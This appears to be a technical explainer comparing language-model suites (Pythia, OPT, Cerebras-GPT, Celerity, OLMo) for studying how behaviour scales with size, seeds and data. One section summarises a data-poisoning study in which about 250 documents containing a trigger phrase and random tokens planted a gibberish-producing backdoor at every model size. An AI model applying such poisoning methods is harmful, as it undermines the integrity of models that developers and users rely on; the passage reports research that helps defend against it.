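A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. It determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training documents. EleutherAI trained each model in each copy from only one seed. Biderman and colleagues considered using more, but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

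*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of Pythia's five smallest sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the existing runs, this makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. Each new run used the original recipe and the full Pile but changed both the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches, so the results don't separate these two sources of random variation.

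Average accuracy barely depended on the seed. On tests where the models did better than chance, larger models reliably beat smaller ones, whichever seeds were compared. On four harder tests, models of every size scored close to chance. One run per size therefore seems adequate for measuring broad capability, at least up to 410 million parameters.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000. On a four-option test with 25 per cent agreement by chance, two models with the same size, recipe and overall score would therefore give the same answer to only about 62 per cent of the questions. If the 410M model fails on a particular harmful prompt and the 160M model doesn't, the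 seed is as likely an explanation as the size.

Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The team suspects that the tests are unreliable, because they are small and in places badly written, and that the models' actual bias varies less than the scores. Either way, a modest trend in these scores is weak evidence if each model was trained only once.

Two of the fifty runs failed, both at 410M. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. In a suite with one run per size, such a run would appear as a dip in the trend, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that bad luck had caused it. To find out when the two runs began to fail, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states according to properties of the parameters, such as their overall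 magnitude. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two failed runs departed from that order long before their scores dropped. The method isn't yet much use as a warning, because predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

There are too few runs to establish that instability grows with size, though two of the ten at the largest size tested failed and none of the forty at smaller sizes did. The study does not estimate variation between seeds for the Pythia models from 1.0B to 12B. It cites another team that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each, but that team had not released its intermediate checkpoints.

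In the extra runs, models of every size stopped giving essentially random answers at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. If this milestone depends on the number of tokens and not on tokens per parameter, it matters for fixed-ratio suites, where a model with 100 million parameters would stop training at about that point. Pythia alone can't show whether the milestone depends on tokens or steps, because its batch size never changes. However, van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work on other models in which a related change, the appearance of components that continue repeated patterns, happened at about 2.5 billion tokens.

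### Term frequency: a claim that the design supports

Biderman and colleagues used the deduplicated models to test whether a model does better on things its training text mentions often. Earlier studies had found that it does, but they had few checkpoints and couldn't show when in training, or at what model size, the effect appears.

In the main test, the models multiplied a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. Each prompt contained zero, four, or sixteen worked examples. For each value of the first number, the researchers averaged accuracy over all values of the second, then counted how often the first number had occurred in the training text up to the checkpoint being tested. They compared the most frequent tenth of these first numbers with the least frequent tenth. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts with four worked examples.

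| Step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

By the end of training, the two larger models were 66 and 76 points more accurate on frequent numbers than on rare ones, while the gap for the 1.0B model was only 13 points. Results were similar for addition and for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For TriviaQA, the researchers measured frequency by counting the training sequences that mention all the key names in a question and its answer.

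Every row of the table compares models trained on each number equally often, which makes the claim about size a strong one. In a fixed-ratio suite, extra exposures could also have widened the gap. No one has measured seed variation at these sizes, but the choice of seed is unlikely to explain differences of more than 50 points.

The claim about timing is weaker. Biderman and colleagues describe a phase change after 65,000 steps, with no such correlation at earlier checkpoints. But their figures show gaps of about 30 points at step 39,000 in both larger models, and the gaps grow steadily from there. A correlation that grows over training in models of 2.8B and above fits the data better than one that appears suddenly.

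The 2.8B threshold also depends on the prompt. Without any worked examples, the gap at the end of training was 4 points for the 2.8B model and 15 points for the 1.0B model. Of the four sizes in the table, only the 12B model had a large gap, of 42 points.

Small models got most of the multiplication problems wrong whatever the numbers were, so they had little room to do better on frequent numbers. The gap between frequent and rare numbers at 160M may be narrow only because the model can't multiply. Frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply by. Text mentions 1, 2 and 10 more often than 67, and people find them easier too. The researchers observed the frequencies and didn't alter them, so the experiment shows that the gap widens with size at equal exposure, but not that frequency causes all of it.

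The study found no frequency effect in models below 2.8 billion parameters. It tested only models trained on one corpus, the Pile, with one schedule and at most 300 billion tokens. The 1.0B model's gap hardly moved between step 39,000 and the end, which suggests that somewhat more of the same text would have changed little. But a model with a billion parameters might well learn to multiply frequent numbers, or all numbers, from trillions of tokens or from text richer in arithmetic. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 20 times as many tokens as any Pythia model, and the Pythia results don't show at what size the effect would appear with that much data.

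### OPT: a wider range and looser control

OPT has nine sizes, and its largest model has nearly 15 times as many parameters as Pythia's largest. Zhang and colleagues assembled a corpus of about 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes, from books, stories, news articles, Reddit discussions and parts of the Pile. They left out parts of the Pile that made training unstable in trials with a 1.3B model. They also removed near-duplicate documents, which they say were particularly common in the Pile.

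The OPT models processed about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1.7 passes through this corpus. If the first pass finished before the second began, about two thirds of the documents appeared twice and the rest once. The deduplicated Pythia models were trained with less repetition, which could affect a comparison of memorisation between the two suites.

| Size | Tokens per parameter | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Peak learning rate |
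|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2,400 | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 0.0006 |
| 350M | 860 | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1.3B | 230 | 1 million | 300,000 | 0.0002 |
| 2.7B | 110 | 1 million | 300,000 | 0.00016 |
| 6.7B | 45 | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00012 |
| 13B | 23 | 4 million | 75,000 | 0.0001 |
| 30B | 10 | 4 million | 75,000 | 0.0001 |
| 66B | 4.5 | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00008 |
| 175B | 1.7 | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00012 |

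Unlike Pythia, OPT has models on both sides of the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With 300 billion tokens, a model at that ratio would have 15 billion parameters, which falls between OPT's 13B and 30B models. Under the cube-root loss formula, the 175B model's limited size adds 0.06 nats to its predicted loss, and its limited data adds 0.14. Doubling its training text would lower the predicted loss by 0.028 nats, while doubling its parameters would lower it by only 0.012. A behaviour that levels off among the largest OPT models may therefore need more training text.

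OPT's batch size grows eightfold from the smallest models to the 13B and 30B models, then halves for the largest ones. After 10,000 steps, the 125M model has processed about 5 billion tokens and the 13B model about 40 billion, so comparing OPT models at the same step mixes the effect of model size with the effect of data, which can't happen in Pythia. Comparing them at the end of training avoids this, but the larger model may still have made far fewer updates.

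The 175B model's training also differed from that of the others. Its learning rate took 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, to reach its peak, compared with 375 million tokens in the smaller models. During the run, the loss repeatedly diverged, rising sharply instead of falling. Each time, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update early in training, briefly tried a different optimiser, and switched to a newer version of the training software. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the learning rate clearly affected the model's error on held-out text.

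These interventions were sensible ways to rescue an expensive run, and the team published a logbook of them, but they mean that the 175B model didn't follow a fixed recipe. If a behaviour changes smoothly from 125M to 66B and then jumps at 175B, the interventions could have caused the jump, and we can't rule this out with only one run at that size. A trend that is visible without the 175B model is safer to rely on.

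Outside researchers can examine OPT's training history much less closely than Pythia's. Meta released the models up to 66B openly and the 175B model on request. Biderman and colleagues found fewer than ten public checkpoints, for the 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B models only. The training corpus isn't public, so nobody outside Meta can count how often a number or name occurred before a given step, or repeat the term-frequency study on OPT.

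The two suites are still useful together, because five Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B, have OPT counterparts with broadly the same architecture and the same number of parameters outside the embeddings. (The labels can differ, as with Pythia's 410M model and OPT's 350M.) The models in each pair also had the same number of training tokens, to within rounding. If a behaviour differs within a pair, the cause is unlikely to be size or the number of training tokens. It is more likely to be the content of the text, its repetition, the batch size or smaller details of the training recipe. If the same trend with size appears in both suites, it is less likely to be a peculiarity of one corpus.

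### OPT models at equal perplexity

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's unreleased checkpoints, with between 18 and 36 for each of six OPT sizes from 125M to 175B. They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.08 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

To measure ability, they used 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for the six sizes largely overlapped, so models with the same perplexity did about equally well regardless of size. Du and colleagues later found the same pattern in their own models, so the result doesn't depend on one corpus or one team.

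Their other plots separate some of the effects of scale:

- **At equal training tokens**, larger models did better. This is the size effect at equal data, and it is the comparison that the finished OPT models offer.
- **At equal compute**, smaller models did better, except for the 125M model. This is the trade-off between parameters and text, and it goes the other way.

Both results make sense given OPT's token budget. The 6.7B model finishes after 300 billion tokens, and the 175B model reaches the same compute after about 11.5 billion, less than 4 per cent of its training run. The 125M model is the exception because it had long since made most of the improvement it could get from training on more text.

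The comparison at equal compute exaggerates the advantage of small models, because the large models' checkpoints come from early in a long learning-rate schedule, which raises their loss. Correcting for this is unlikely to reverse the result for sizes as far apart as 6.7B and 175B, but it might for neighbouring sizes.

Xia and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. For about 102,000 tokens in passages from books, they tracked whether each model's prediction was improving, settled or getting worse during training. Some predictions that got worse in the 1.3B model got worse and then improved in the larger models. The 1.3B model's training may only have stopped too early to show the recovery, so studying that model alone would suggest that training makes these predictions worse. Most of the curves for these predictions also overlapped when plotted against perplexity, but the 1.3B model's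 curve for the tokens it got worse at predicting didn't.

A more serious exception came from a search for text to which small models assign higher probabilities than large ones do. Such text was surprisingly hard to find. Larger models assigned higher probabilities even to wrong answers and strings of random tokens, because they are better at picking up patterns in the preceding text. The researchers eventually generated suitable text by subtracting the 30B model's probabilities for each next token from the 125M model's and choosing among the tokens that remained. The resulting text was grammatical but often made little sense. For example, one sentence begins with "Fortunately" and goes on to complain about the day.

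Perplexity on this text rose steadily with model size, including at sizes not used to generate it and in a different model family, GPT-Neo. Checkpoints show that the 1.3B and 125M models both assigned the text increasing probability at first. With further training, that probability fell for the 1.3B model but never for the 125M model. Models of different sizes with the same overall perplexity therefore behaved differently on this text.

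The exception matters for safety research because the text resembles a known fault, fluent writing with false or incoherent content. The text comes from a procedure designed to find disagreement, so it doesn't show how often models at equal perplexity differ in ordinary use. The 74 tasks can't show that either, because they are all multiple-choice and the researchers mostly reported averages, which could hide opposite trends in individual tasks. Accuracy on single tasks also fluctuated considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

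## Cerebras-GPT gives each size 20 tokens per parameter

Cerebras Systems, an AI chip maker, released the seven Cerebras-GPT models in March 2023. They range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and, like Pythia, were trained on the Pile. In the release post, Dey and colleagues describe the suite as a complement to Pythia. Pythia trains every size on the same number of tokens, which allows like-for-like comparisons between sizes, but its small models train well past the point where a larger model would have used the compute better. Each Cerebras-GPT model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, so it should reach roughly the lowest loss possible for its compute. Because data grows with model size, a trend across the suite shows the joint effect of both.

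| Model | Training tokens | Share of the Pile | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Peak learning rate | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 2.2 billion | 0.6% | 246,000 | 9,000 | 0.0006 | Linear |
| 256M | 5.1 billion | 1.4% | 541,000 | 9,400 | 0.0006 | Linear |
| 590M | 11.8 billion | 3.2% | 541,000 | 22,000 | 0.0002 | Linear |
| 1.3B | 26.3 billion | 7.1% | 1.08 million | 24,000 | 0.0002 | Cosine |
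| 2.7B | 53.0 billion | 14% | 1.08 million | 49,000 | 0.0002 | Cosine |
| 6.7B | 133.2 billion | 36% | 2.13 million | 63,000 | 0.00012 | Linear |
| 13B | 257.1 billion | 69% | 1.47, then 2.21 million | 135,000 | 0.00012 | Cosine |

The shares assume a corpus of 371 billion tokens, the size of the Pile when tokenized with the GPT-2 vocabulary that Cerebras used. The step counts are tokens divided by batch size.

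From the smallest model to the largest, parameters grow about 117-fold, and so do training tokens. Compute grows about 8,800-fold, from 2.6 × 10¹⁸ to 2.3 × 10²² operations. In Pythia, parameters grow about 170-fold and compute only about 150-fold. The two suites end at nearly the same compute, but Cerebras-GPT's smallest model took about a sixtieth of the compute of Pythia's. (The approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D would give a growth of about 13,500-fold for Cerebras-GPT. Dey and colleagues also counted the operations that it ignores, which are a larger share of the total in small models.)

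The ratio stays at 20 tokens per parameter only if the parameter count includes embeddings, which make up 36 per cent of the 111M model and 2 per cent of the 13B model. Without embeddings, the ratio falls from about 31 in the smallest model to about 20 in the largest, and the parameter count grows about 178-fold between the two.

### What else changes with size

With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the batch size, the number of updates or both must change with model size. Every Pythia model makes 143,000 updates. The 13B Cerebras-GPT model makes almost as many, but the 111M model makes only about 9,000, even though its batches are a ninth the size of the 13B model's final ones. If a behaviour takes a certain number of updates to appear, the small Cerebras-GPT models may lack it only because they made too few.

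Other changes were the team's choice. The peak learning rate falls by two-thirds between 256M and 590M, stays there up to 2.7B, and then falls again. The learning rate decays linearly in four models and along a cosine curve, which is flatter at the start and the end, in the other three. Dey and colleagues found that linear decay tends to work better, yet they used cosine for the largest model. The warmup lasts 375 million tokens at every size, which is 17 per cent of training for the 111M model and 0.15 per cent for the 13B model. The team also switched the 13B model to larger batches after 84 billion tokens, because the gap between its training and held-out losses was widening.

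The ratio of width to number of layers also changes, from roughly 80 in the five smallest models to 128 in the two largest. None of these differences is likely to have a large effect by itself, but a kink in a trend at 590M or 6.7B could come from them.

The share of the Pile that a model trains on matters most for studies of memorisation. Dey and colleagues shuffled the corpus across all its documents, so even the smallest model's 0.6 per cent should resemble a random sample. However, they didn't remove duplicates, so the larger models train on more repeated text as well as more text overall. If a document appears twice in the corpus, the chance that a model trains on both copies is about 48 per cent for the 13B model and less than 1 in 25,000 for the 111M model.

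### How the team tested the ratio

Every model in the suite has the same ratio, so Dey and colleagues ran separate tests to see whether another ratio would be better. They trained models with 111, 256 and 590 million parameters at several ratios around 20, and compared each final loss with the suite's overall trend at the same compute. All three sizes did best between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, and the loss was nearly flat from 20 to 40. At this scale, repeating a run with a different seed changes the loss by about 0.35 per cent, and most differences between ratios were no larger than that.

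These tests are decent evidence that the best ratio isn't far from 20, but they can't distinguish 20 from 30. They also stop at 590 million parameters. The evidence for larger models is indirect. Pythia's 12B model, at 25 tokens per parameter, came within 0.3 per cent of the Cerebras-GPT trend, and the smaller Pythia models, with their higher ratios, were further from it.

Whether 20 tokens per parameter is exactly optimal matters more to a developer with a budget to spend than to a researcher studying trends. Cerebras-GPT keeps the ratio constant, so comparing its models shows the joint effect of more parameters and more training tokens even if the ratio isn't exactly optimal.

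### The fitted law and the cost of other ratios

Dey and colleagues fitted a law to the suite that predicts loss from compute alone:

L(f) = (f / 5.984 × 10²²)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

Here f is the number of operations in training, and L is the loss on the Pile's test set, in nats per GPT-2 token. For the 13B model's 2.3 × 10²² operations, the law gives a loss of 1.580, and the actual loss was 1.572. They agree partly because the 13B model was one of the points used to fit the law. As a better test, the team had predicted the model's loss from a similar law fitted to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the prediction was within 0.5 per cent.

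Doubling the parameter count in this suite quadruples compute, which multiplies the part of the loss above 0.5066 by 4^(−0.0737), or about 0.90.

The law is a floor plus a power of compute, which is the form the loss formula implies when the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. Its floor of 0.51 is far below the 1.5 to 1.8 in the formulas fitted to other text, a gap that seems too large for a difference in corpora to explain. Over a limited range of compute, a low floor with a small exponent gives nearly the same curve as a high floor with a large one, so the law is safer for interpolating between these models than for estimating how low the loss on the Pile could go.

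The team also derived a formula for the cost of training at another ratio, r:

ΔL(r) = 0.023 × [ln √(20/r)]²

ΔL is the fractional increase in loss over a model with 20 tokens per parameter and the same compute. Dey and colleagues fitted it to points that they read off a graph by Hoffmann and colleagues. They used three compute budgets for the fit and checked it on a fourth. The increase is zero at a ratio of 20 by construction, and it is symmetric around 20 on a logarithmic scale, so ratios of 10 and 40 both raise the loss by about 0.3 per cent. A ratio of 100 raises it by about 1.5 per cent.

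Pythia's 70M model is an extreme test of both formulas:

- It took 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations to train, for which the law gives a loss of 2.054. Its actual loss was 2.504, about 22 per cent higher.
- Its ratio is about 4,280 tokens per parameter. The penalty formula gives 0.023 × 2.68², or about 17 per cent.

So the penalty formula accounts for about three quarters of the excess. It is more accurate for Pythia's 410M model, where it gives 7.4 per cent and the actual excess is 6.6, and for the 1.0B model, where it gives 4.2 and the actual excess is 3.5. The larger error for the 70M model is unsurprising, because the formula has no term for model size and that model is very small outside its embeddings and far from 20 tokens per parameter.

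### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A team training a suite has to choose a learning rate for each size, but trying many at 13 billion parameters would take too much compute. Under the usual method, standard parameterization, the best learning rate changes as a model's layers get wider. Developers therefore borrow values from earlier models and adjust them when training becomes unstable.

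Dey and colleagues did this for their seven main models and got uneven results. The 2.7B model's loss is about 0.8 per cent below the fitted law, while the 6.7B model's is about 1 per cent above it. Across the suite, the standard deviation around the law is 0.66 per cent. The team thinks it was lucky with the settings for the 2.7B model.

Maximal update parameterization, or µP, is a set of rules designed to keep the best settings nearly the same at every width. Each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so changing every parameter by the same amount has a larger total effect. µP compensates for this. Developers tune the settings on a small model. For a model m times as wide, they divide the learning rate and the variance of the random starting values by m in the fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters. They also divide the model's output scores by m and rescale the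 scores it uses to relate tokens to one another.

Dey and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The best combination had a learning rate of 0.006. They then trained models from 111M to 2.7B with the same settings and no further tuning. The 2.7B model is ten times as wide as the 40M model, so the learning rate in its fully connected layers was reduced to 0.0006.

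On average, the µP models' loss was 0.43 per cent below the scaling law, and the scatter around the trend fell from 0.66 to 0.04 per cent. The new scatter is suspiciously small, because if seeds alone change the loss by about 0.35 per cent, five models trained once each should scatter by roughly that much. Either µP also makes runs more repeatable, which the team didn't report testing, or these five models fell close to the trend by chance. The improvement in consistency is probably real, but 0.04 per cent is too small to use as a margin of error.

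Scatter of this kind can distort a trend. According to the law, the loss should fall by 0.162 nats between the 2.7B and 6.7B models, but it fell by 0.130, about a fifth less. The likely cause is that one model had better settings than the other, but someone comparing only those two models might conclude that scale was starting to bring smaller improvements. Any behaviour that follows loss would show the same false slowdown, and a behaviour more sensitive to the learning rate could show a bigger one.

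Pythia and OPT could have the same problem, since their learning rates also vary with size. A trend over a whole suite is much more reliable than a comparison of neighbouring sizes. Cerebras-GPT's loss falls by 1.04 nats from 111M to 13B, and a 1 per cent error in the loss at either end would change this by less than 0.03. The µP models would be better for fine comparisons, but they stop at 2.7B, and Cerebras's initial release contained only the seven models with standard parameterization.

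### Is 20 a constant?

Under the loss formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale only if the exponents α and β are equal. Otherwise, it is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

Published fits differ on whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute. With the unrounded 2022 values of Hoffmann and colleagues, it rises from about 20 at the compute used for the 111M Cerebras-GPT model to about 45 at that used for the 13B model. With the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it falls from about 25 to about 20. The exponents in the refit differ by less than their standard errors, so a constant ratio is a reasonable approximation over this range. But if the best ratio rises with compute, as in the fit by Li and colleagues, Cerebras-GPT's largest models were trained on somewhat too little text for their size.

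The number 20 also depends on how much text a token holds. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, tested this with 988 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The models used an architecture that takes in raw bytes and groups them into segments, which play the role of tokens. The researchers could set the average segment length anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the size of the model. For each compute budget C and average length T, they looked for the number of bytes of text, B, that gave the lowest loss, and fitted a power law:

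B ∝ C^0.475 × T^0.479

The best number of bytes grows with T, with a fitted exponent close to one half. The exponent would be 1 if the best number of tokens per parameter were the same for every tokeniser. Longer tokens save compute because the same text takes fewer of them, and an exponent of one half means that developers should use this saving equally for more text and more parameters. The ratio of bytes to parameters then stays constant, while the ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the tokeniser. Limisiewicz and colleagues found the same pattern in models with ordinary tokenisers.

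At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter. This is about 13 tokens per parameter for a common tokeniser that averages 4.57 bytes per token on English text, and 60 for a model that treats every byte as a token. The figure of 13 isn't directly comparable with 20, because Limisiewicz and colleagues trained on different text and left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Their exponents are also slightly below one half, so the best number of bytes per parameter would fall by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute.

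The models in one suite share a tokeniser, so a constant number of tokens per parameter is also a constant number of bytes per parameter. Comparisons between suites have to allow for different tokenisers. The Pile comes to about 371 billion tokens in Cerebras-GPT's vocabulary and 334 billion in Pythia's, so a Pythia token holds about 11 per cent more text. The 25 tokens per parameter of Pythia's 12B model hold about as much text as 28 of Cerebras-GPT's.

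### Fixed-ratio suites above 20

Most developers now overtrain their models, and several newer fixed-ratio suites use higher ratios too.

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in effect creating several fixed-ratio suites. Each model trained on one of three public collections of web text. The four smallest sizes cover ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, except where a collection had too little text to avoid repetition. The nearly parallel lines they found for loss come from these four sizes.

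Gadre and colleagues tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, using a search over 435 small models, and reused them at every other ratio, so the heavily overtrained models may have had less suitable settings. The result also covers only loss, and other behaviours could show different trends at 20 and 320 tokens per parameter.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter and varied the text. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters), 25 corpora and three seeds. At 1 billion parameters, all three seeds ran to the end of training, while the extra runs at smaller sizes stopped if they reached a quarter of the largest model's compute.

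The suite was built to test whether small experiments can identify the best training text. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million parameters. For about 80 per cent of pairs of corpora, the ranking matched which one was better at 1 billion parameters. The suite's main advantage for research on scale is that it can show whether a trend holds across many kinds of text, which Pythia can't do with its two versions of one corpus. The extra seeds also give a margin of error. On most of the ten tests, the accuracy of 1B models trained on some corpora had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one corpus is better.

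Magnusson and colleagues list their single ratio of tokens to parameters as a limitation. They couldn't use an earlier method for predicting scores that had separate terms for parameters and tokens, because the two always rise together in their finished models. They had to predict loss from compute alone.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Celerity, a newer family in which Cerebras returned to the idea. It has five sizes, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, in three bands of 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The highest ratio balances the compute needed to train a model against the compute needed to run it. The team estimates that a model trained at 234 tokens per parameter needs 62 per cent fewer parameters than one trained at 20 to reach the same loss, but 67 per cent more training compute. Doubling the compute again would save only about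 another 11 per cent of the parameters.

The title refers to a regularity in how loss falls during training. Bergsma and colleagues divided each model's loss at every point in training by its final loss, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes then nearly coincide, or collapse, if three things are the same:

- the ratio of tokens to parameters;
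- the shape of the learning-rate schedule;
- the optimiser's timescale, which is the fraction of the run over which it averages its past updates.

The timescale equals the batch size divided by the product of learning rate, weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) and training tokens. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the best timescale depends only on the ratio of tokens to parameters, so a fixed-ratio suite can use one value throughout. The original Cerebras-GPT used a weight decay of 0.1 at every size, and its timescale, like some of its other settings, changes unevenly with size, from about 0.6 for the 13B model to about 2.3 for the 590M model.

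The collapse lets researchers check whether a run has gone wrong, which is difficult when a suite has only one run per size. When Celerity's 1.8B model was trained at 234 tokens per parameter, its loss visibly rose only after 90 per cent of the run. The team compared its curve with the 500M model's and found that the two had begun to separate at about 60 per cent, when the job restarted on a different hardware allocation. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. They fixed it and repeated the run from before the curves separated. This check wouldn't work in a fixed-token suite such as Pythia, where the ratio of tokens to parameters changes with size, so the curves of small and large models differ in shape even when nothing has gone wrong.

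A departure from the common curve is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault. In the 234 band, the larger models' training loss also left the curve late in training, although their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections.

### A safety experiment that uses the rule

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* uses a fixed-ratio suite and finds that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes with model size. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text.

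They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into each model's training text, regardless of its length. They trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt and behave normally otherwise.

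The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size and every amount of clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13B model.

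## OLMo recipes change with model size

The Allen Institute for AI built its OLMo models to compete with other models of their size, not to form a controlled suite, and it changed the recipe between sizes. Researchers still use them to study scale because the Institute publishes nearly everything about how it made them. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) said that one reason for this openness was to help researchers study biases and risks. They released the first models' training data, code and logs, along with more than 500 checkpoints.

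Pythia is about as open as OLMo, but its models are weaker. On eight tests of science and common sense, the first OLMo 7B averaged 69.3 per cent and Pythia's 6.9B model averaged 63.0. Later OLMo models are much stronger. On MMLU, a set of exam questions where guessing earns 25 per cent, the first OLMo 7B scored 28 and OLMo 2 32B scored 75. Stronger models make it easier to study behaviour that depends on answering hard questions.

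### Stages of training

The first OLMo models trained in a single stage. OLMo 2 added a second and Olmo 3 a third:

- Pretraining uses a broad mix of text, mostly web pages, and takes at least 90 per cent of the compute.
- Midtraining is shorter and uses selected data, such as strictly filtered web pages, academic papers, instructions with answers, and synthetic maths problems. The learning rate falls to zero by the end.
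- Long-context training uses sequences of 65,536 tokens, eight times as long as in Olmo 3's earlier stages, so that the model can handle long documents.

For some models, the developers ran midtraining several times from the same checkpoint, each time with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the averaged model consistently beat the individual runs.

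| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Long-context tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining batch (tokens) | Pretraining schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 trillion | None | None | 1,700 | 4 million | Linear |
| OLMo 7B | 2.46 trillion | None | None | 350 | 4 million | Linear |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 50 billion | None | 2,800 | 2 million | 5-trillion cosine, stopped at 4 |
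| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 3 × 50 billion, averaged | None | 580 | 4 million | 5-trillion cosine, stopped at about 4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 3 × 100 and 1 × 300 billion, averaged | None | 430 | 8 million | 5-trillion cosine, completed |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 3 × 100 and 1 × 300 billion, averaged | None | 210 | 8 million | 6.5-trillion cosine, stopped at about 6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion | 890 | 4 million | Cosine with a stretched second half |
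| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 2 × 100 billion, averaged | 100 billion | 180 | 8 million | 5.93-trillion cosine, stopped at 5.5 |

The ratios cover all stages and use the parameter count in each model's name, except for Olmo 3 7B, which has 6.8 billion parameters, and the two 1B models. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the first models' training text, lists 1.2 billion parameters for OLMo 1B, and the compute that Walsh and colleagues report for OLMo 2 1B implies about 1.4 billion.

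Each OLMo generation has its own pretraining mix. The first models used a 2-trillion-token sample of Dolma. OLMo 2 used a 3.9-trillion-token mix that is over 95 per cent web text, and Olmo 3 used a 5.9-trillion-token mix of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources.

### Token budgets change less than the rest of the recipe

Each generation is close to a fixed-token suite, although the numbers in the table are uneven. For every doubling of parameters, total training tokens grow by about 8 per cent in the first OLMo and 11 per cent in OLMo 2, and shrink by about 2 per cent in Olmo 3. In a fixed-ratio suite, they would grow by 100 per cent. A trend within one generation therefore includes the effect of size at equal data and only a little of the effect of data. The other changes that accompany size are a larger problem for interpreting the trend.

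The first OLMo comes closest to a controlled comparison. Groeneveld and colleagues shuffled the training text the same way for every run and released a second 7B model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same number as the 1B model. With only two sizes, the comparison can't show the shape of a trend.

In OLMo 2, the larger models were trained on more repeated data. The pretraining mix holds 3.9 trillion tokens, and training made about one pass through it for the 7B model, about 1.3 for the 13B model and nearly 1.6 for the 32B model. If the 32B model reproduces more of its training text than the 7B model, part of the reason may be that it was trained on more than half of the documents twice.

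### Olmo 3 7B and 32B

The two Olmo 3 models share a tokeniser and a pretraining mix, but they differ in many other ways:

| | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens per parameter | 870 | 170 |
| Parameter updates in pretraining | 1.41 million | 0.66 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Learning rate at the end of pretraining | 0.00003 | 0.000062 |
| Midtraining | One run | Average of two runs |
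| Long-context tokens | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 64 |
| Width | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Attention | Multi-head | Grouped-query |

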